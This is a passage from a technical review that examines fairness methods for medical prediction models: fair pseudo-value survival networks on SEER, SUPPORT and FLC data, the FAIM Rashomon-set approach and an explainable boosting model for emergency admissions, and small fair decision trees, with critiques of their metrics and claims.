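A patient who is event-free at two and a half years has a 0.89 chance of remaining so until year five. Each patient who stayed in the study also represents one who left, so the difference between the actual outcome and 0.89 counts twice. This gives 0.89 + 2 × (1 − 0.89) = 1.11 for a survivor and 0.89 + 2 × (0 − 0.89) = −0.89 for a late event. These values average 0.80, the Kaplan–Meier estimate for the group, although they are not themselves probabilities.

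Rahman and Purushotham train with the loss J(1 − 2S) + S², where J is a patient's pseudo-value and S is the predicted survival. They present it as a new loss that should handle heavy censoring better than the usual squared error, (J − S)². But the two differ only by J − J², which does not depend on the prediction, so the same model minimises both.

Fair DeepPseudo passes all the predictors through five shared layers, so any predictor can change the effect of any other. Fair PseudoNAM gives each predictor its own small network, adds up their outputs and converts the sum to a probability:

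S(t|x) = σ(f₁(x₁, t) + f₂(x₂, t) + … + fₚ(xₚ, t)),

where σ turns log-odds into a probability. The curves can differ from one time point to the next, so the model does not assume proportional hazards.

The main versions of both networks use the individual fairness penalty with a weight of 0.1. The penalty applies when the predicted survival of two patients differs by more than 0.01 times the distance between their records. If this is the cosine distance, which is at most 2, predictions can differ by no more than 2 percentage points without penalty. To avoid the penalty, the model must then give almost the same prediction to a patient with a small tumour and one whose cancer has spread. Hu and Chen describe penalties of this kind as simply encouraging smoothness in a model's output. The penalty does not refer to race, so any effect on racial gaps is indirect.

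### Results with the penalty

The table gives results for about 25,000 breast cancer patients in SEER, the American cancer registry. The spread is roughly the average difference in predicted survival between two patients. The racial gap is the largest difference between a racial group's average predicted survival and the overall average.

| Model | C-index | Brier score | Spread | Racial gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
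| Cox | 0.806 | 0.153 | 0.271 | 0.112 |
| Deep network, no penalty | 0.818 | 0.145 | 0.255 | 0.086 |
| Fair deep network | 0.805 | 0.165 | 0.129 | 0.065 |
| Additive network, no penalty | 0.799 | 0.153 | 0.240 | 0.095 |
| Fair additive network | 0.797 | 0.155 | 0.208 | 0.107 |

The fair deep network has the smallest racial gap, and it ranks patients about as well as the Cox model. The penalty hardly changed the additive network's accuracy, but the network's racial gap rose slightly, by 0.012. None of these figures has an error margin, so that rise may be due to chance.

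Most of the deep network's gain looks like the shrinkage described earlier. The spread of the penalised network's predictions is about half that of the unpenalised one's, and its Brier score is worse. If all predictions had moved halfway towards the average, the racial gap would have halved to about 0.04. It fell only to 0.065, so racial differences make up a larger share of the remaining variation between patients' predictions. Part of the shrinkage may come from shorter training, because the fair networks trained for at most 100 passes through the data and the others for up to 5,000.

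A model with a smaller racial gap in predicted risk is not necessarily more accurate. During follow-up, 35% of the Black patients in SEER died, compared with 25% of all patients. Because follow-up varied, these shares are not risks, but they suggest that a correct model would have a gap of about 0.10. The Cox model and the fair additive network have gaps close to that. The fair deep network may understate the risk of Black patients.

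The additive network did worst on SUPPORT, the study of seriously ill hospital patients. Its C-index was 0.715 with the penalty, against 0.765 for the fair deep network, although their Brier scores were almost equal at 0.188 and 0.190. The racial gap was at most 0.016 in every model, so the penalty had little to correct.

Readability does not explain this loss of ranking ability, because the ordinary Cox model is at least as easy to read and scored 0.742 on the same patients. An additive network can fit straight lines as well as curves, so it should be able to come close to a Cox model. Its failure to do so suggests a problem with how it was fitted.

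The same experiments included the fair Cox models of Keya and colleagues, which performed almost exactly like ordinary ones. In SEER, the penalty lowered the linear model's racial gap only from 0.112 to 0.102 and left its C-index at about 0.81. Rahman and Purushotham call this surprising. One possible reason is that they used the same penalty weight for every model. A weight of 0.1 can have a large effect with one training loss and almost none with another, and they published no results for other weights. The comparison therefore covers only one point on each model's fairness-accuracy frontier, and those points are at different levels of fairness.

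Hu and Chen ran both fair networks again for their own study. The table adds the ordinary linear Cox model from the same study.

| Data | Measure | Fair deep network | Fair additive network | Ordinary Cox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLC | C-index | 0.808 | 0.783 | 0.803 |
| FLC | Brier score | 0.123 | 0.181 | 0.174 |
| SEER | C-index | 0.709 | 0.702 | 0.703 |
| SEER | Brier score | 0.182 | 0.223 | 0.213 |

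The deep network again did better than the additive one, this time with clearly better Brier scores as well. The additive network did no better than an ordinary Cox model on any of the four figures. The absolute values are not comparable with those in the first study, where the C-indices in SEER were about 0.1 higher, but both studies favour the deep network. Neither study gives a developer who wants a readable model much reason to choose this additive network over a Cox model.

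### Weights for uneven censoring

Some kinds of patients leave a study sooner than others. To allow for this, Rahman and Purushotham also trained versions of both networks in which each patient's loss is multiplied by 1/G(t|x), where G(t|x) is the estimated chance that a patient with record x is still under observation at time t.

The weighted versions had much smaller racial gaps in SEER, at 0.033 for the deep network and 0.048 for the additive one, but their Brier scores were far worse.

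| Data | Share censored | Deep network's Brier score, unweighted → weighted | Additive network's Brier score, unweighted → weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUPPORT | 32% | 0.190 → 0.217 | 0.188 → 0.218 |
| FLC | 70% | 0.137 → 0.462 | 0.153 → 0.485 |
| SEER | 75% | 0.165 → 0.474 | 0.155 → 0.427 |

Rahman and Purushotham describe their fair models as similar or slightly better at ranking and "slightly worse" on the Brier score. This description fits the unweighted versions but not the weighted ones. A Brier score of 0.474 is about what a developer would get by predicting a 21% chance of survival for everyone in a population where 75% survive. The C-index does not reveal this problem, because it stayed at 0.779 for the weighted deep network.

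The weights were also unlikely to correct the bias. Because they depend only on the patient's record, patients with the same record get the same weight. The best prediction for that record is still the average of its pseudo-values, so if uneven censoring has distorted those values, it will distort the prediction too. A correction would have to change the pseudo-values. Very large weights can also make training unstable, which would explain why the damage was greatest where most patients were censored.

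Another experiment tested censoring more directly. Rahman and Purushotham selected equal numbers of patients from each group, all of whom had died. They relabelled half of the majority group as censored and shortened those patients' recorded follow-up by random amounts. The patients' real survival did not change, so an ideal model would have the same gap between groups before and after the relabelling.

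| Data and groups | Fair Cox | Fair deep network | Fair additive network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEER, by race | 0.056 → 0.149 | 0.043 → 0.115 | 0.054 → 0.055 |
| SUPPORT, by race | 0.007 → 0.083 | 0.019 → 0.058 | 0.013 → 0.059 |
| FLC, by sex | 0.013 → 0.088 | 0.005 → 0.046 | 0.003 → 0.063 |

In SEER, the additive network's gap barely changed, while the other two models' gaps more than doubled. This was the additive network's best result in the study, but it did not recur in the other two datasets, where every model's gap grew and the two networks were closer to each other than to the Cox model.

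With censoring weights, the additive network's racial gap in the relabelled SEER data fell to 0.015, well below the gap before relabelling and the smallest in the experiment. But its C-index was 0.536, barely better than chance, so the gap alone is a poor basis for judging the model.

### Choosing the fairest of many accurate models

The theory of Rashomon sets suggests that a developer can produce many almost equally accurate models and pick the fairest, instead of adding a penalty. In *FAIM*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) tested this with logistic regressions that predict which emergency patients will be admitted to hospital, using records from a Boston hospital and from about 1.8 million emergency visits in Singapore.

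FAIM starts from the most accurate logistic regression. Fitting this model also estimates how uncertain each coefficient is and how the errors in different coefficients are related. FAIM uses these estimates to draw random sets of coefficients around the best ones, and discards any set whose accuracy falls too far below the best. It repeats the process for models that leave out race, sex or both.

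The software then ranks the models by fairness on patients set aside for this purpose. It calculates three gaps between groups defined by race and sex together: m₁ in true positive rates, m₂ in true or false positive rates, whichever is larger, and m₃ in the sum of the two error rates. The index is

1/(m₁m₂ + m₂m₃ + m₃m₁).

For Boston, the ordinary logistic regression has gaps of 0.316, 0.316 and 0.301, which give an index of 3.4, while the model FAIM chose has gaps of 0.134, 0.147 and 0.140, which give 16.9. Clinicians can browse the ranking on an interactive chart and pick a lower-ranked model if they have a medical reason.

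In Singapore, the ten fairest models all left out race, and the 100 least fair all included it. Liu and colleagues kept sex in the model they chose there because leaving it out made little difference and they knew of no sex bias in Singapore's admissions. In Boston, they left out both race and sex.

The table shows the Boston results on new patients. The last column is the average of sensitivity (the true positive rate) and specificity (the share of patients sent home that the model classified correctly).

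| Model | Gap in true positive rates | AUROC | Average of sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 0.316 | 0.790 | 0.720 |
| Race and sex left out | 0.159 | 0.787 | 0.718 |
| FAIM | 0.134 | 0.786 | 0.718 |
| Reweighted patients | 0.206 | 0.789 | 0.720 |
| Regression with a fairness penalty | 0.146 | 0.786 | 0.717 |
| Regression with a fairness constraint | 0.037 | 0.706 | 0.706 |
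| Adversarial neural network | 0.158 | 0.743 | 0.682 |

FAIM more than halved the gap and lost almost no ranking ability, but just leaving out race and sex achieved 86% of that reduction. In Singapore, FAIM reduced the gap from 0.299 to 0.234, and leaving out both variables achieved 72% of that reduction. Searching through hundreds of models reduced the gap by about two more percentage points in each hospital.

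The constrained regression achieved its very small gap with a smaller loss of accuracy in Boston than its AUROC suggests. Liu and colleagues treat the difference between its AUROC of 0.706 and the ordinary regression's 0.790 as a serious loss of performance. But their version of this method produces only yes-or-no answers, and the AUROC of a yes-or-no rule is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. That average is 0.720 for the ordinary regression, so the constraint lowered it by 1.4 percentage points. For a hospital that needs only a yes-or-no flag, this method may be a better choice than FAIM. The loss was much larger in Singapore, where the average fell from 0.733 to 0.664, and yes-or-no answers are no use to a hospital that needs to rank patients or estimate their risk.

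Liu and colleagues judge accuracy by AUROC, sensitivity and specificity, but do not compare calibration. This is a serious gap because FAIM searches among models with similar AUROCs, and AUROC does not reflect calibration. A model without race can be miscalibrated for some racial groups even when its error rates are more equal. Developers who use FAIM should check calibration in each group before accepting the chosen model.

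FAIM had a smaller gap and a higher AUROC than the adversarial network, the only black box in the comparison. That network ranked patients less accurately than an ordinary logistic regression did, so it is a poor guide to how well black boxes can perform on these records.

Random draws may also miss the fairest model, especially when there are many coefficients. Laberge and Vidal instead use mathematical optimisation in *Fairness and Sparsity Within Rashomon Sets* to calculate how far fairness can improve or worsen among all models of nearly equal accuracy. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues ask in *Be Intentional About Fairness!* how much unfairness a developer can remove by choosing deliberately among good models, and whether an arbitrary choice would do as well.

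Liu and colleagues list survival outcomes as future work, and the group addressed them in 2025 with a method called FASM. The sampling step would suit a Cox model, because fitting one also yields coefficients with known uncertainty. The developer would have to re-estimate the baseline hazard for each draw, because the C-index does not depend on it, and correct the true positive rates for censoring.

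### An additive model on the same hospital's records

In *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Şakiroğlu and Çolak (2026) used the same Boston database to compare an additive model with a stronger black box. Their additive model was an Explainable Boosting Machine, which adds up one curve per predictor and a few surfaces that show how two predictors act together. They tested it on 77,481 visits by patients from a later period than the training patients.

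The additive model had an AUROC of 0.817 using information from the first two hours of a visit, compared with 0.821 for a large set of boosted trees. The difference is statistically significant but would rarely matter to a doctor. After recalibration, the additive model's calibration slope was 0.98, close to the ideal of 1, and its Brier score fell from 0.218 to 0.185.

Şakiroğlu and Çolak also report an AUROC of only 0.742 for logistic regression and conclude that curves are necessary. Their comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of curves, because ordinary logistic regression reached 0.790 on the same database in the FAIM study. The two studies used different predictors and patients, but a gap this large suggests that Şakiroğlu and Çolak's logistic regression was poorly specified.

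The additive model's error rates were almost the same for men and women, differing by 1.7 percentage points in both true and false positive rates. FAIM's chosen model had a difference of 1.8 points in true positive rates between the sexes, down from 7.4. The additive model achieved a similar difference without any fairness method, even though sex was one of its predictors.

Age made a larger difference. The model identified 87% of admissions among patients aged 65 or over and 75% among younger patients, but it wrongly flagged 44% of the older patients who went home, compared with 32% of the younger ones. This pattern is expected in theory because 56% of the older patients were admitted, compared with 31% of the younger ones. Using separate thresholds for the two age groups narrowed both differences to less than 3 percentage points, but patients with the same predicted risk would then be classified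 differently because of their age.

Şakiroğlu and Çolak did not report results by race, though the largest gap in the FAIM study was between racial groups, at 25 percentage points in true positive rates before any correction. They also did not report the black box's results for each group. Their study is good evidence that an additive model can match a black box in accuracy, but it does not show which of the two has more even results across groups.

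Both emergency studies also predict a doctor's decision rather than the patient's need for a bed. If doctors wrongly send patients from some groups home more often, a model with equal error rates would reproduce those decisions equally well for every group.

### The price of a small tree

The experiment by Jo and colleagues asks more of an interpretable model, because their trees ask at most three questions about a person. They give the whole tree to an optimisation program, which searches for the most accurate one that satisfies

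|share of group a given a positive answer − share of group b given a positive answer| ≤ δ,

or a similar limit on error rates. The program has up to three hours for each tree. The accuracy loss of 4.2 percentage points mentioned earlier is an average over data on reoffending, income and credit.

Jo and colleagues present the trees' near-full equality between groups as an advantage, but it is impressive only if the trees are also clearly more accurate than one that makes the same prediction for everyone, which would satisfy any limit on differences between groups. In the income data, about three-quarters of people earn no more than $50,000, so a tree that predicts this for everyone would be about 75% accurate and perfectly equal.

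To compare interpretability across kinds of model, Jo and colleagues count the smallest number of parameters needed to make one prediction, which they call decision complexity. These are the counts for the income data:

| Model | Decision complexity |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 12 |
| Tree with three questions per person | 15 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 1,300 |
| Ordinary decision tree | 5,101 |
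| Random forest | 273,861 |

By this count, a logistic regression is as simple as the small tree, and it uses every predictor. The 4.2-point loss is therefore better attributed to using very short trees than to interpretability. An ordinary decision tree with no depth limit scores well above a neural network on the same count.

Counting connections is a poor way to measure the interpretability of additive networks. In Fair PseudoNAM, each predictor has its own network with layers of 128, 64 and 32 units, which makes more than 10,000 connections per predictor and about 135,000 for the 13 predictors in SEER. By this count, it would be among the least interpretable models, yet a reader needs to look at only 13 sets of curves. Jo and colleagues also rate how easily a person could work through each model, but these ratings are their own judgement, not the result of a user test.

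### Whether readable curves help people find unfair effects

An additive model makes a gap between groups easier to investigate. Its prediction is a sum, so the average difference between two groups' predictions is also a sum, with one part for each predictor. The figures for this invented emergency model are average contributions to the log-odds of admission.

| Predictor | Men | Women | Difference |
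|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| Pain score | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Lowest oxygen level | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Age | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Deleting the term for sex would leave a difference of 0.10, and the pain score is the obvious term to check next. Its contribution is unfair if nurses record lower pain scores for women in the same condition, but not if men in this hospital really arrive in more pain. The table looks the same in both cases, so the reader needs to know how the hospital records pain.

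Refitting the model after deleting the term may also bring back some of the difference, because the curves for other predictors whose values differ between men and women can take over part of the deleted term's effect.

The FAIM study includes a real case that resembles this one. The model chosen for Boston relied less on the patient's pain score than the ordinary regression did, and Liu and colleagues point to research on sex differences in how emergency patients describe pain. The pain score may plausibly have had an unfair effect even though nobody had listed it as sensitive. But the software reduced the score's weight while searching for smaller gaps, and the researchers explained the change afterwards, so nobody found the problem by reading the original model.

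Liu and colleagues used an additional explanation method, SHAP, to compare the importance of predictors even in a logistic regression, because coefficients for measurements and categories are not on the same scale. Ning, Liu and Liu (2025) describe a more basic problem in *Advancing ethical AI in healthcare through interpretability*, which is that equally accurate models can rely on different predictors. The pain score may explain a gap in one model, while the way patients arrived may explain it in another, so a reader who sees only one model may correct the wrong predictor. They recommend studying how much each predictor's importance varies across many good models.

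The curves from Fair PseudoNAM can also be misread. When Rahman and Purushotham trained it on SUPPORT with a group penalty, the contributions of sex and race became nearly equal across groups, which they take as a sign of fairness. But even if the curve for sex is flat, predictions can differ between men and women because the contributions of other features can still differ on average. With the individual penalty, the confidence bands around the curves in FLC narrowed, which they interpret as greater confidence in the estimated effects. A penalty that pulls predictions together would also make repeated fits agree more closely, whether or not the fits are right.

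Some curves are difficult to interpret even for the people who built the model. In the Boston additive model, patients given a wider variety of drugs in the emergency department have a lower predicted chance of admission, if the total number of doses is held constant. Şakiroğlu and Çolak suggest that this reflects patients who improve after treatment for several symptoms and then go home, but a doctor who saw only the curve might conclude that the model was wrong. The model also splits the effect of how a patient arrived into separate terms for walking in and coming by ambulance. Şakiroğlu and Çolak warn that the curves may not represent causes, even though they can be inspected.

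The colorectal cancer screening model described earlier is a stronger example of researchers finding and correcting an unfair effect in a readable model. Zink and colleagues fitted the effect of family history separately for each group and found that it predicted cancer only in White participants. They corrected this by adding two terms that were easy to write down and check. Reading the model without race would not have revealed the problem, because its single coefficient for family history looked reasonable.

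Ning and colleagues argue that transparency helps clinicians take part in removing bias and makes hospitals more likely to adopt the result. Their main example, FAIM, did not test whether clinicians find more unfair effects when they can see the model. A direct test would plant a known bias in a set of records, then give some clinicians an additive model's curves and others a black box with SHAP explanations. It would count how many in each group found the bias and how many raised false alarms.
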